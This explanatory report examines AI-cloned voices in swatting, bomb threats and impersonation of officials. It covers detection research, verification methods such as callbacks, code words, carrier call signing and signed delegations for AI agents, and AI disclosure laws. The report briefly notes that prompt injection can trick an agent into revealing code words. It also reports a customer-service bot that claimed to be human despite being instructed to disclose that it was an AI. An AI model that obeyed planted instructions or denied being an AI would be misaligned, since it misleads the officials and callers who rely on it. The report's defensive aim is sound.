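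The impersonation of Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, came to light a few weeks earlier. Someone posing as her texted and called elected officials and business executives, some of whom heard a voice like hers that may have been AI-generated. Lee notes that the calls did not come from Wiles's number. That was a better clue than anything in the voice, and the odd account name might have been a similar clue for the people contacted by the Rubio impostor.

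Both impostors targeted officials, but scammers in Osceola County, Florida, imitated an official to deceive the public. FOX 35 Orlando's *AI scammers clone deputies' voices to demand money from Osceola County residents* reports that at least 40 residents received calls from supposed sheriff's deputies, who typically claimed that the resident had missed jury duty or was wanted for arrest and then demanded money. One voicemail used the voice of Captain Steve Moser. *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice* (Cole, 2026) calls Moser the sheriff, but the sheriff is Chris Blackmon, who reported the scam. Blackmon's office knows of nobody who paid.

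Blackmon said of the message, "It's his voice, his face". He presumably knows Moser's voice well, and he did not say that anything sounded wrong.

### A bomb threat in Yuba County

On the evening of 17 August 2026, police in Yuba County, California, learned of a threat to bomb Wheatland Union High School unless someone left $15,000 in cash in a specified box. The voice making the threat was AI-generated, according to World Journal's Chinese-language report *AI語音「詐彈」攻擊*. Officers checked the area around the school before dawn. The superintendent, Nicole Newman, soon described the threat as a hoax, but the district did not want to risk students' safety. The search of the large campus found nothing, but it took longer than expected because few bomb-sniffing dogs were available, and the school cancelled the day's classes.

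The next morning a similar threat named the high school and a nearby middle school, which also cancelled classes, according to CBS News' *AI-generated bomb threat at Yuba County schools disrupts classes for 2nd day* (2026). Some parents asked whether a prankster could keep disrupting the school by calling every day.

This caller used the police to disrupt a school, which did not require anyone to mistake the voice for a human one. Newman suspected a hoax early, but the search went ahead, which was reasonable because a synthetic voice doesn't rule out a real bomb. When another anonymous caller threatened "schools in Wheatland", the schools opened on their normal schedule. Newman told families that by then guards had been posted overnight, camera footage had shown no intruders, and officers had swept the campuses again. Those checks were much better grounds for opening than any opinion about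 the caller's voice.

The public accounts don't explain how anyone determined that the Wheatland voice was AI-generated. In April 2026, a caller made a false bomb threat to a high school in Burbank, California, and demanded money. The police thought the caller was using a voice-modulating device, according to the Burbank Police Department's *False Bomb Threat at Burbank High School* (2026). A sheriff's spokesman in Cook County, Illinois, was unsure about a scam voicemail he had heard. "It either sounds AI-generated or it's somebody trying to mask their voice," he said in FOX 32 Chicago's *Callers pose as Cook County deputies, demand cash over fake warrants*. Many reports of AI voices may be based on similar guesses.

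### How well do people detect cloned voices?

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial service and tested listeners recruited online. In one experiment, 300 listeners each heard about 40 clips, roughly half of them cloned, and classified each as real or AI-generated. The clips averaged about five seconds. Listeners correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and wrongly called 32.6% of the real voices AI-generated. Random guessing would give 50% on both measures. About a fifth of the listeners did no better than chance on the clones.

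Another experiment in the same paper is closer to the situation of a minister who receives a voicemail from "Rubio". A separate group of 304 listeners, who weren't told that some voices might be artificial, heard pairs of clips and decided whether the same person was speaking in both. When they heard a real person and that person's clone, they judged them to be the same speaker about 80% of the time. The typical listener made that mistake in only 11% of the pairs that came from two real people with similar voices. However, these listeners didn't know the speakers, and a minister who had often talked to Rubio might do better.

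Three earlier studies that Barrington and colleagues cite found accuracies between 70% and 80%, compared with an average of about 64% in their own test. Better cloning software could explain the fall, but the studies used different voices and clips, so the numbers don't show a clear trend. Other researchers had found that people judge AI-generated faces to be more human than images of real people. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same was true of voices, using both clones and AI voices that had no particular human original. They found no such effect for either type, although the clones did sound realistic.

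Brief practice doesn't seem to help people recognise AI voices. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026) found that short training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but did not make the listeners better at telling those voices from human ones. The paper proposes more specialised training that would teach people to use the differences their brains already register. This may work, but until someone shows that it does, a dispatch centre has little reason to send its staff on a short course in recognising AI voices by ear.

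Listeners in the classification test did better with longer clips and unscripted speech, so Barrington and colleagues suggest that a listener in doubt ask open-ended questions to prolong the conversation. Dispatchers question callers anyway, which should give them some advantage. But they also have to type an address and decide whom to send while they listen. Listeners in these experiments only had to judge the voice, and the recordings were much clearer than most phone calls.

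The voice clones are now about two years old. In KBIA's *AI hoaxes are deceiving 911 dispatchers*, Mel Maier, who heads APCO International, an association of emergency communications staff, says that hoax voices used to be easy to recognise but now pause and say "uh" like anyone else. A busy dispatcher in 2026 would probably have a hit rate below 60.8%.

### Does a suspicious voice change the response?

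Suppose a caller reports a gunman in a house, and the dispatcher thinks there is a 50% chance that the report is true. Then the dispatcher begins to feel that the voice sounds artificial. To give this impression as much weight as possible, assume that every hoaxer uses a clone and every honest caller speaks naturally. At the rates that Barrington and colleagues measured, a dispatcher would have this impression in 60.8% of hoaxes and 32.6% of true reports. The chance that the report is true becomes

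0.5 × 0.326 / (0.5 × 0.326 + 0.5 × 0.608) ≈ 35%.

That is still well above the 20% threshold for sending armed officers in the earlier example. The dispatcher's suspicion would change the decision only if the chance had been between 20% and about 32% beforehand. If some hoaxers use their own voices, the suspicion is even weaker evidence.

Dispatchers behave much as this arithmetic implies they should. April Heinze of NENA, another association of 911 professionals, told KBIA that responders will arrive in force even when there are signs of a hoax, because the caller always reports a life-or-death emergency.

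A dispatcher's doubts about a call can still help the officers on their way. The Public Safety Threat Alliance's *Public Safety Threat Report* (2026) notes that the first assessment of a call can determine whether officers arrive with weapons drawn or approach cautiously. If the dispatcher tells them that the call may be a hoax, help still arrives, and an innocent family is less likely to be shot. This seems to me a much better use of those doubts than deciding whether to send anyone. But the dispatcher should say only that the call may be a hoax, because the experiment's listeners misjudged about one in three real voices.

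### What dispatchers report

APCO International and the Public Safety Threat Alliance, a group that shares information about cyber threats, surveyed emergency communications staff between 4 December 2025 and 30 January 2026 and received 766 responses. At least one swatting incident in the previous year was reported by 641 respondents, including 68 who reported more than ten. KBIA reported that about 14% of respondents said hoaxers had used AI tools against them.

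The text of the Public Safety Threat Alliance report has a different figure, 262 instances of AI-generated voices. If each came from a different respondent, that would be 34% of respondents. Both figures could be right if about 107 respondents (14%) described 262 calls between them, but this is only a guess.

Neither figure shows how common AI voices are in hoax calls, because dispatchers noticed the voices by their robotic tone, flat rhythm or unusual phrasing. A good clone has none of these, so it would not be counted in the survey. A human hoaxer reading flatly from a script might be counted as AI.

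The size of the error depends on how well dispatchers can identify the voices. Let a be the share of hoax calls that use an AI voice, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate. The share of hoax calls that dispatchers label as AI is then

a × h + (1 − a) × f.

Suppose dispatchers in a survey label 14% of hoax calls as AI, and wrongly label 2% of the human ones. If they catch 60% of the AI voices, about 21% of hoax calls actually use AI. If they catch only 20%, the same survey result means about 67% do. Nobody knows the dispatchers' detection rate, and it probably falls as the voices improve, so dispatchers could report fewer AI calls in next year's survey even if hoaxers made more of them.

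The survey also has more ordinary weaknesses. People chose whether to answer, and those with a recent hoax in mind may have been more likely to respond. Two colleagues could have described the same call, and sixty respondents could not say how many swatting incidents their centre had handled. Still, the survey shows that many dispatchers now hear voices they believe to be synthetic, which is enough reason for a centre to plan for such calls.

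To measure how common AI voices are in hoax calls, investigators would need to trace a sample of hoaxers and find out what they used, or at least have specialists examine the recordings. The records for this are poor. In the survey, 277 respondents said no central or outside body tracked their centre's swatting data, and 445 wanted a national database.

### Automatic detectors

Software can look for traces of synthesis that people miss. *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (2023) describes two approaches. A voice generator's maker can add a watermark, a hidden signal that the right software can detect. Without a watermark, a detector can search the recording for inconsistencies, from statistical irregularities in the sound to oddities in the meaning.

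Modern forensic techniques are better than people at detecting certain differences between real and AI voices, according to Barrington and colleagues, but they usually analyse a recording after the event. That suits a voicemail to a foreign minister, who can wait an hour for the result, but not a 911 call. Watermarks help only if the generator adds them, so a voice without one may still be synthetic. The paper calls detection tools essential, though it clearly describes their limits. Farid, one of its authors, co-founded a company that develops such tools and may have a financial interest in that conclusion.

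A detector on an emergency line would have to raise very few false alarms. Anoka County receives about 1,100 calls a day, so a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of genuine callers would cast doubt on about 11 of them a day. Callers with a bad line, a speech impairment or an unfamiliar accent might be flagged more often, because the software could classify their voices as unusual. A good score on clean recordings is not enough, so before buying a detector, a centre should ask for its false-alarm rate on real telephone calls, including calls from people who are screaming or struggling to breathe.

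The 2023 paper also mentions reports that cloned voices could fool the software financial institutions use to identify people by voice. A ministry that installed similar software to recognise its own officials might trust a clone more than it would an unfamiliar caller.

### True reports in synthetic voices

Even a perfect detector would show only whether a machine produced the voice. An official needs to know whether the report is true, or whether the sender is who they claim to be. Both human and machine-produced voices can be used to give true or false reports, by genuine senders or impostors.

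| | True report or genuine sender | False report or impostor |
|---|---|---|
| Human voice | Most emergency calls | An ordinary swatting call |
| Synthetic voice | A phone's crash call; a caller who types because she can't speak; a caller using a translation program | The Wheatland bomb threat; the voicemails from "Rubio" |

An emergency call centre that treated every synthetic voice as a hoax would fail some people who need help. Someone who cannot speak may depend on a program that reads typed words aloud, and a tourist may use a phone app that translates what he says into spoken English. As these programs improve and more people use them, a synthetic voice will become weaker evidence of a hoax, even if detectors get better at identifying one.

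A human voice doesn't prove a caller's identity either, because people made hoax calls long before anyone could clone a voice. Some impostors use only written messages, which a voice detector can't check. The Rubio cable also described an April 2025 campaign in which a hacker posed as a State Department official in emails to private accounts. The hacker copied the department's address and logos and showed "extensive knowledge" of its naming conventions and internal documents, according to TRT World. The department's industry partners attributed the campaign to someone associated with Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

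How much a detector's result matters depends on what the caller claims. If a voicemail is supposedly from Rubio and a reliable detector flags the voice as synthetic, the recipient has strong reason to distrust it, because Rubio would rarely send a clone of his own voice. If an unknown woman reports that her father has collapsed, the same result gives little reason to doubt the report, and the dispatcher should send the ambulance.

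A minister who doubts that a voicemail is from Rubio can check by calling the State Department, using a code word agreed in advance or verifying signed caller information. These checks test the caller's identity more directly than trying to work out what produced the voice, which isn't necessary, and they can expose a human mimic as well as a clone.

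## What checks can establish who or what is communicating?

Suppose a county emergency manager gets a text message that appears to come from the phone of an engineer at a nearby dam, asking her to close the road below it. She needs to find out four things. The first is which device or account sent the message. The second is who or what is using it, since the engineer may have lost the phone or given an AI assistant access to it. The third is whom the sender is acting for (the principal), which might be the company that runs the dam. The fourth is whether the sender has the authority to make this request, which an assistant set up by the company to report daily water levels may not have.

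Identifying the device does not establish who or what is using it. Assuming that it does is riskier with AI agents, because people often give an agent their own passwords, according to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. An email from the engineer's account may then come from her agent, even though the account's records show only her name.

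The common checks differ in which of these questions they answer:

| Check | Device or account | Who or what is using it | Principal | Authority for this request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Callback to a number on file | Not for the original message | Only for the person who answers | Yes, if the number is current | Yes, if the person who answers knows |
| Code word | No | Only that the sender knows the word | Yes, if the word is still secret | Only if the word covers one kind of request |
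| Second official | No | No | Only if that official makes separate enquiries | Only if that official makes separate enquiries |
| Data with a direct 911 call | Yes, usually with a location | No | No | No |
| Carrier's signature on the number | Yes, at the highest level | No | No | No |
| Signed delegation to an AI agent | Yes | Yes, unless somebody has stolen the agent's key | Yes | Yes, within the stated limits |

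None of them establishes that the message is true. An engineer with every right to request a road closure can still misread a gauge.

### Callback, code words and a second official

To make a callback, the official writes down the request, ends the contact and looks up the supposed sender's number in the agency's own records. A number given in the message is useless, because an impostor would supply their own. The official then calls the organisation and asks whether it made the request and whether the person answering can confirm it. This works because an impostor seldom controls the organisation's telephone line.

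A callback can still fail if the number is out of date, if an attacker has diverted the line, or if the person who answers is dishonest or hasn't heard about the problem. An AI system may also answer the call. If a dam company uses the same system to send alarms and to answer the phone at night, the callback doesn't independently confirm the alarm. The official should ask for a human, and ask that human to look at the dam or at an instrument the system doesn't control.

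Code words are faster and work over a bad radio link. Two organisations agree on a word, and the caller says it. But anyone who overhears the word can use it. NIST identifies the same weakness in bearer tokens, digital passes that give software access to a service, because they work for whoever holds them.

If each word on a numbered list is used only once, an impostor can't reuse a word they overheard. The official asks the caller for word 14, for example, and then crosses it off. But an impostor could keep the official talking while an accomplice phones the dam, claims to be calling from the county and asks for word 14. Dam staff should therefore give out a word only in calls they placed themselves.

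An AI agent that can read its code words may also be tricked into revealing them through prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in text that the agent reads and the agent follows them. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, describes a safer arrangement for software passwords, in which a separate vault holds the password and the agent gets only a reference to it.

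Dispatchers can also test a caller's knowledge. APCO is developing criteria for suitable questions, its chief executive said in an NPR report that KBIA republished. The questions would be so detailed that an AI system couldn't guess the answers or find them in a public database or on social media. Asking which side of the house the kitchen is on might expose a hoaxer, but an honest passer-by would also be unable to answer, as would a genuine AI agent that has data on the water level behind a dam but none on the building.

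Requiring a second official to confirm an order protects against one person being rushed, bribed or mistaken. It does little against an impostor if both officials read the same convincing message. The second official is much more useful with a different job, such as checking a river gauge while the first calls the sender back.

Confirmation also becomes less useful when people are asked for it too often. NIST describes attackers who send a victim repeated login prompts until the victim approves one without thinking, and warns that agents which keep asking for permission similarly teach people to click "allow". An official who approves twenty routine AI requests a night will probably approve the next one out of habit. Agencies should reserve the second signature for rare and serious requests.

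### Data that come with a 911 call

In an NPR report on KBIA's site, April Heinze of NENA says that a direct 911 call comes with a location, a callback number and the name of the phone's owner, and that it is "really impossible" to fake the location. That may be too strong, but the telephone network supplies these data, so a caller can't change them simply by lying. However, the data don't show who is holding the phone. A phone without a service plan can also reach 911, and the centre then has no working number to call back.

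The caller's location also determines which centre gets a 911 call, so a hoaxer who wants armed officers at a house three states away can't just dial 911. Heinze says swatters therefore usually call a police department or courthouse, whose staff transfer them to the 911 centre. These places have ordinary phone numbers that anyone in the world can dial, and the call provides little more than a caller ID, which the caller may have falsified. According to Heinze, such calls can't be traced.

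A dispatcher who knows that a life-or-death report came in by transfer has a reason to question the caller more closely, and noticing the transfer takes no extra time. The transfer is a much weaker clue when the caller represents an organisation. A dam's control room may be in another county, where 911 would reach the wrong centre, so a genuine operator would also call an ordinary number.

### How carriers sign caller information

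To make caller ID harder to fake, or "spoof", US carriers use a system called STIR/SHAKEN, in which the caller's carrier vouches for the number. *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2023), from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone companies, divides the system into a technical process for checking caller ID and a set of rules for issuing the certificates behind it.

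The technical process relies on digital signatures. A carrier signs with a private key, which it keeps secret, and others check the signature with the matching public key. When a customer places a call, the carrier creates a short record of the calling number, the number dialled, the time and how much it knows about the caller. It signs this record and sends it with the call. The receiving carrier fetches the signing carrier's certificate, which contains the public key, and confirms that an approved authority issued it. It then checks that the signature fits the record, that the numbers match those of the call, and that the record is recent. It can show the result on the recipient's phone.

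What the carrier knows about the caller is the attestation level. 46 Labs' *Attestation Levels of Stir/Shaken calls*, a telecoms vendor's guide, defines three:

| Level | What the carrier vouches for | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| A, full | It knows the customer, who may use this number | A subscriber on the carrier's own network |
| B, partial | It knows where the call originated, but not whether the caller may use the number | A phone behind a company's switchboard |
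| C, gateway | It knows only where it received the call from | A call from abroad |

The system verifies that the caller ID matches the caller's telephone number (FCC, 2023). It doesn't examine what the caller says or whether a human is speaking, so these levels don't rank callers by honesty. A dam operator calling through its company switchboard may get a B and a foreign minister a C, while a hoaxer with an ordinary mobile contract gets an A. An AI system calling from its developer's own number could also get an A, even if its report were entirely invented.

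Carriers can also give high attestation ratings too freely. According to Caller ID Reputation's *Analyzing Attestation Ratings and STIR/SHAKEN Signed Robocalls* (2022), a vendor's blog post, many unwanted automated calls carried ratings that supposedly verified their origin. The FCC has since tightened the rules for carriers that hire another firm to sign their calls. These carriers must now decide the rating themselves and use their own certificates, according to PolicyRisk's *FCC Cracks Down on Robocalls with Strict Caller ID Rules* (2025).

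A missing signature proves little, because some carriers lacked the equipment to take part and older parts of the network can lose the signature on the way. Messages sent through an app, like those from the Rubio impersonator, get no carrier signature. STIR/SHAKEN is most useful for confirming that a call showing the dam's number came from that number, which helps only if the official already knows the number.

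### The extension for emergency calls

Telephone networks can mark emergency calls for priority, so that they get through when lines are crowded. Anyone who could forge the mark could get priority for their own calls, perhaps thousands of them. *RPH Values for Emergency Services* (Dolly and Wendt, 2021; RFC 9027), an internet standard, extended the signing system to cover these marks.

For a call to the emergency services, the signed record contains the caller's number, the emergency number, the time and a priority level from 0 to 4. If the emergency communications centre (also called a public safety answering point, or PSAP) calls back, the new record gives the centre's number as the caller and the original caller's number as the destination. It can also include a signed label, "psap-callback". If the label has any other value, the receiving network must treat the check as failed. Only a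 party with authority over the priority marks may sign them, and a carrier that changes a mark must sign the new version.

The signed label protects the return call, which the other checks do not cover. Somebody who has just reported a prowler may reasonably doubt an unexpected call from "911", especially in a county where scammers have posed as deputies. The label lets their phone network confirm that the centre is calling. It covers only return calls to people who called an emergency number, so it wouldn't help a dam operator recognise a county official who calls to check an email. The priority mark also doesn't show that a report is true, since a hoaxer who dials 911 can get one too.

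### Credentials for AI agents

A telephone number can identify a company's line, but thousands of copies of an AI agent might share that line. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues (2024) propose giving an ID to each instance of a system, such as a single chat session. They compare this to aircraft IDs, which identify a particular Boeing 747 and also lead to information about other 747s. They consider IDs most warranted for systems that could have a large effect on the world, for instance by contacting real people.

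An AI agent's ID is, at minimum, a unique identifier, and it could link to safety documents or certifications, according to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025). It could also help detect an agent that harms several organisations. For example, if three counties received false flood warnings, they could use the ID to discover that one instance had sent them all. Its developer could then stop that instance without shutting down the others.

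Agents can lose or share an identity more easily than an aircraft can. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* acknowledges that IDs can be stolen. According to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*, the Kantara Initiative, a digital identity organisation, says that operators can clone agents at scale and that an agent's credentials may remain usable after it is gone. An ID that anyone can copy doesn't establish who is using it, so the agent needs a secret key to prove that the ID is its own.

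Even a well-protected ID doesn't show whom the agent acts for. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that outsiders should be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that this person has permitted the action. In their design, one digital token identifies the user and another identifies the agent. A third, signed by the user, links the two and records what the agent may do and until when.

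Credentials could also state an agent's limitations. South and colleagues imagine a medical agent that can read only text but has access to a patient's file containing a video assessment. Because the records system has no information about this limitation, nobody tells the doctor that the video went unexamined. In an emergency, a dam's agent might disclose that it reads pressure sensors but can't view camera footage, so the official would know to ask a person to check the footage.

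The proposal builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people give an app access to their calendar or sign in to one website through another. Reusing them should make adoption easier, but they don't fully suit agents. According to *AI Identity*, OAuth 2.0 assumes that a person is present to consent and that permission passes from one program to one service. But an agent may work all night and pass part of the job to another agent. Without a proper way to do this, developers tend to let the agent pose as the user or give it a permanent key with broad access, and the recipient can no longer tell who authorised what.

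*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension, would require the recipient to check every link in such a chain. No agent could pass on more permission than it had. An agent allowed to request the evacuation of two valleys could let a second agent request the evacuation of one of them, but not of a third valley. The rule is sensible, but *AI Identity* found no widely deployed token format that carries a verifiable chain of this kind.

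NIST is trying to turn these ideas into something organisations can use. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked the public basic questions, including how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action and how its keys should be revoked. The first effort would cover agents inside businesses but not external agents from untrusted sources, such as an unknown agent that contacts the police.

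NIST received more than 600 responses and has since decided to consider consumer uses as well. In October it published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). They call for each agent to have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and for its access to be minimal, temporary and revocable, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. They also call for a record of each agent's actions that the agent can't alter.

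NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet every principle. A practice guide with tested examples is still to come, and the NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, is still inviting comments, according to its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (NIST now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, under an executive order.) A county can't yet buy a standard product that checks any agent, but it could arrange simpler checks with a few organisations it already knows.

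### Following one signed delegation

Suppose a regional water agency uses an AI agent to monitor a dam and contact the county below it. The delegation could work as follows.

1. In spring, the agency's staff visit the county's emergency office and hand over the agency's public key. Because they do this in person, the county knows whose key it is.
2. At 18:00 on the night in question, the agency's duty engineer signs a delegation with the agency's private key. It names the agent, the agent's own public key and the county as recipient. It permits the agent to report water levels and to request the evacuation of zones A and B. It expires at 06:00.
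3. At 02:00 the agent writes an evacuation request for zone A. Software adds the time and a message number, signs the request with the agent's private key and sends it with the delegation attached.
4. The county's software checks the agency's signature on the delegation. It then takes the agent's public key from the delegation and checks the signature on the request. If anyone has changed a word, this fails.
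5. The software confirms that the delegation covers zone A and is still in force, and that the message number is new, so that nobody can resend last month's alarm. It also asks the agency's server whether the engineer has revoked the delegation.
6. The official sees a short result saying that the agency's AI agent sent the request and was authorised to do so.

All this takes seconds if the connection works. Suppose the engineer noticed at 01:30 that the agent was sending nonsense and revoked its delegation. At 02:00 the county's software would find the revocation on the server and reject the request. But if the connection had failed at 01:00, the county would have only old information and might accept the request. A specification from the Decentralized Identity Foundation requires delegations to be revocable except when parts of the network can't reach each other.

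The county can still check whether a delegation has expired without a connection, because it needs only a clock. A thief could misuse a one-hour delegation for at most an hour, compared with twelve hours for the one in the example. But the engineer would have to renew it every hour, and a long power cut could prevent renewal, leaving a genuine agent without authority during the flood. The agency might reasonably choose twelve hours for water-level reports and a much shorter period, or separate approval, for evacuation requests.

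Separate approval seems the better choice for something as serious as an evacuation. CIBA, a standard described in *AI Identity*, lets a request start on one device and a person approve it on another. The agent could prepare the request, and the engineer would approve that specific evacuation on her phone. She might be asleep, so the county would also need a rule for unapproved requests, such as treating them as a reason to investigate.

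A valid delegation doesn't protect against a broken sensor or a manipulated agent. A credential on the Philadelphia tip would have given the police somebody to call, but the tip would still have been invented. Dominic Forrest, chief technology officer of the identity company iProov, raised a related problem at a conference covered in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*: an agent may present a valid login even though nobody has verified the specific action it is about to take.

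### An evacuation request at 02:00

Most counties have no such system, so consider one that has only a telephone, a code word and a list of contacts. At 02:00 a synthetic voice calls the duty official on an ordinary line. It says that it is an AI system acting for the operator of a dam, that water is leaking through the dam, and that the county should evacuate 2,000 people in the valley below. The official has one colleague on shift. Their first ten minutes might look like this:

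| Minutes | Official | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Records the fault, the affected area and when the flood might arrive | Finds the dam's emergency plan and contact list |
| 1–2 | Asks for the code word and checks the caller's number and any carrier signature | Sends a patrol car to look at the dam or the river |
| 2–5 | Calls the control room on the number in the plan and asks a person to inspect the dam | Checks an independent river gauge |
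| 5–8 | If nobody answers, tries the duty engineer and then the state's dam safety office | Wakes the staff and drivers an evacuation would need |
| 8–10 | Decides whether to order the evacuation | Prepares the public warning |

The times are guesses, and the county should test them in an exercise. The patrol car may not arrive within ten minutes, but its report can still help correct a wrong decision later. Checking the code word and caller ID takes less than a minute and helps identify the operator. The callback is better evidence because a person at the dam may also confirm the leak. An independent gauge can show an unusual flow no matter who made the call, although a normal reading doesn't rule out that the dam is about to fail.

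The control room might not answer. It would be easy to treat this as a failed check and dismiss the call, but that could be a bad mistake. Suppose the official initially gives the warning a 15% chance of being true. On an ordinary night the control room answers 90% of calls. When the dam is in trouble, staff are outside or the line is damaged, so it answers only half. After an unanswered callback, the chance that the warning is true becomes

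0.15 × 0.5 / (0.15 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.1) ≈ 47%.

The unanswered call makes it much more likely that the emergency is real. A hoaxer who knows this could block the control room's line with other calls. If half of all hoaxers did so, the control room would fail to answer in 55% of hoaxes, and the chance that the warning is true would be about 14%, almost the same as before. The county therefore needs more than one contact at the dam, and some evidence, such as the gauge, that doesn't depend on the operator's telephone.

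If the checks are still inconclusive, the official can take many steps short of a full evacuation. Officers can close the low road and wait at the bridges. Staff can open a shelter, bring buses to the hospital and tell residents to get dressed and listen for instructions. They can also move people out of a campsite immediately below the dam, where the flood would arrive first. These steps are far less disruptive than moving 2,000 people in the dark, and the county can stop if the warning proves false.

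### When checking takes too long

People can die if checks delay the response to a real emergency. This is a decisive reason not to hold back an ambulance, and dispatchers already send help to doubtful life-or-death calls. They can keep checking while the crew drives and recall it if necessary. An evacuation is harder to reverse, and a false order also does harm, because frightened people crash cars at night and moving very ill patients can kill them.

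Let p be the probability that the warning is true and F the harm from evacuating if it is false, as before. Let D be the extra harm that waiting for the check causes if the warning is true. Suppose for simplicity that the check always gives the right answer. Evacuating at once then has an expected harm of (1 − p) × F, while checking first has an expected harm of p × D. So the official should evacuate at once when p is greater than F / (F + D).

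Some invented values show how much depends on the time available:

| Situation | Extra harm from waiting (D) | Evacuate without waiting if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| The flood is six hours away | 0.05 × F | 95% |
| The flood is half an hour away | 9 × F | 10% |
| The flood is half an hour away, but staff prepare during the check | 3 × F | 25% |

With six hours available, ten minutes of checking is almost always worthwhile. With half an hour, an official who gives the warning a 15% chance should evacuate at once if the staff would wait idly during the check, but should check first if they would use the time to prepare. If a callback then goes unanswered and this raises the chance to 47%, the official should order the evacuation without trying another number.

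Real checks sometimes give no answer or a wrong one, which makes waiting less attractive than the formula suggests. The objection about delay is therefore strong when the flood is close and the check is slow or unreliable. It is much weaker when the official and the dam operator have exchanged keys or code words beforehand, because those checks take seconds. They could make the exchange during an ordinary annual exercise, when the county could also test whether anyone answers the dam's telephone at night.

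## Must an AI system tell an official that it is an AI?

The AI system that phoned the duty official at 02:00 spoke in a synthetic voice and began by saying that it was an AI. European Union law would have required its supplier to make it say so, but California's and Utah's AI disclosure laws would have allowed it to pass for a human.

### The duty in the EU

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act covers AI systems meant to interact directly with people. As worded on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, it requires the provider to design such a system so that these people learn they are dealing with an AI by the time the interaction begins. The provider is the company or public body that develops the system, or has it developed, and offers it or puts it into service under its own name. Someone who only uses the system doesn't have this duty. If a resident has a commercial AI assistant phone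 the fire service about a smell of gas, the assistant's provider must already have built in the disclosure.

The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU amended the act that July, but it extended only one Article 50 deadline, for a separate duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, sound and images. Providers of systems on the market before 2 August have until 2 December 2026 to add those marks, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The act's rules for high-risk systems apply in addition to both duties.

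The duty to disclose covers officials, because the same page includes professionals as well as consumers among the people an AI system must inform. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) add that an AI agent should disclose that it is an AI whenever it is reasonably likely to reach a person, including one who acts for an organisation. Under the guidelines, the agent should also name whoever it is acting for, which Article 50 doesn't mention. A provider could contest that addition, because the guidelines aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

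The Commission expects an AI system on a telephone call to state explicitly at the start that it is an AI. A tone or a vague word such as "assistant" isn't enough. The system must also disclose what it is when asked, which a model may not do reliably. *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a customer-service bot from the company Bland AI that was instructed to disclose that it was an AI but was easily prompted to claim it was human. A provider could avoid part of this problem by having ordinary software play a fixed opening disclosure before the model speaks.

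The duty doesn't apply where it is obvious that the system is an AI. The Commission wants this exception limited to cases where there is almost no doubt, and one of its examples is an in-house assistant for properly trained staff. A dispatcher who uses the centre's AI adviser every day therefore needs no notice. A colleague lent by another agency during a flood might need one, since nobody has trained her on the system. A provider could hardly claim that a human-sounding voice on the phone is obviously an AI, since listeners in the experiments described earlier recognised only about 61% of cloned voices.

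A second exception covers systems that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes, such as an AI agent working undercover in a chat group. Police investigating bribery could presumably use one to write to a mayor without telling him that it is an AI. If they used the same system to tell him about a road closure, it would have to disclose this, because the exception depends on the purpose of each use. The exception also doesn't cover systems that the public uses to report crimes, so an AI call-taker on a police line has to tell callers that it is an AI.

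It is less clear whether the duty covers web forms. The Commission applies it only to systems capable of a two-way exchange, and a tip form like the one in Philadelphia may never send a reply. An agent that submits an invented witness statement to a European police force might therefore fall outside the duty, although the detective who reads the statement needs to know its origin at least as much as someone answering a phone call does.

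Breaches can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That gives established companies a strong reason to comply, but it won't deter an impostor who is already committing a crime. An official therefore can't assume that a caller who doesn't disclose being an AI is human. The law may still help officials spot hoaxes. Once nearly all legitimate AI agents disclose that they are AI, a caller with a synthetic voice who claims to be human is more likely to be a hoaxer, though some will be people using speech or translation programs.

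### The same call in California and Utah

Suppose a dam operator's AI agent telephones a county emergency manager, warns of a leak and doesn't say what it is. The three laws treat this call very differently:

| | EU, Article 50(1) | California's bot law | Utah's AI disclosure law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | The system's provider | Whoever uses the bot | A business dealing with consumers, or a member of a regulated occupation |
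| Is an official covered as recipient? | Yes | Yes | Only as a consumer or a client |
| Is a telephone call covered? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is a flood warning covered? | Yes | No | No |
| Must the agent disclose itself here? | Yes | No | No |

California's bot law took effect in July 2019, when legislators were worried about fake accounts on social media. It defines a bot as an automated online account, according to Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019), which seems to exclude an ordinary phone call. The law wouldn't cover an emailed warning either. Under the text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, the user must intend to mislead someone about the bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of the message, and must be trying to promote a sale or influence a vote. A dam operator sending a true warning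 has none of these aims. Sending the message to an emergency manager wouldn't by itself exempt it, because the law's definition of a person includes government agencies.

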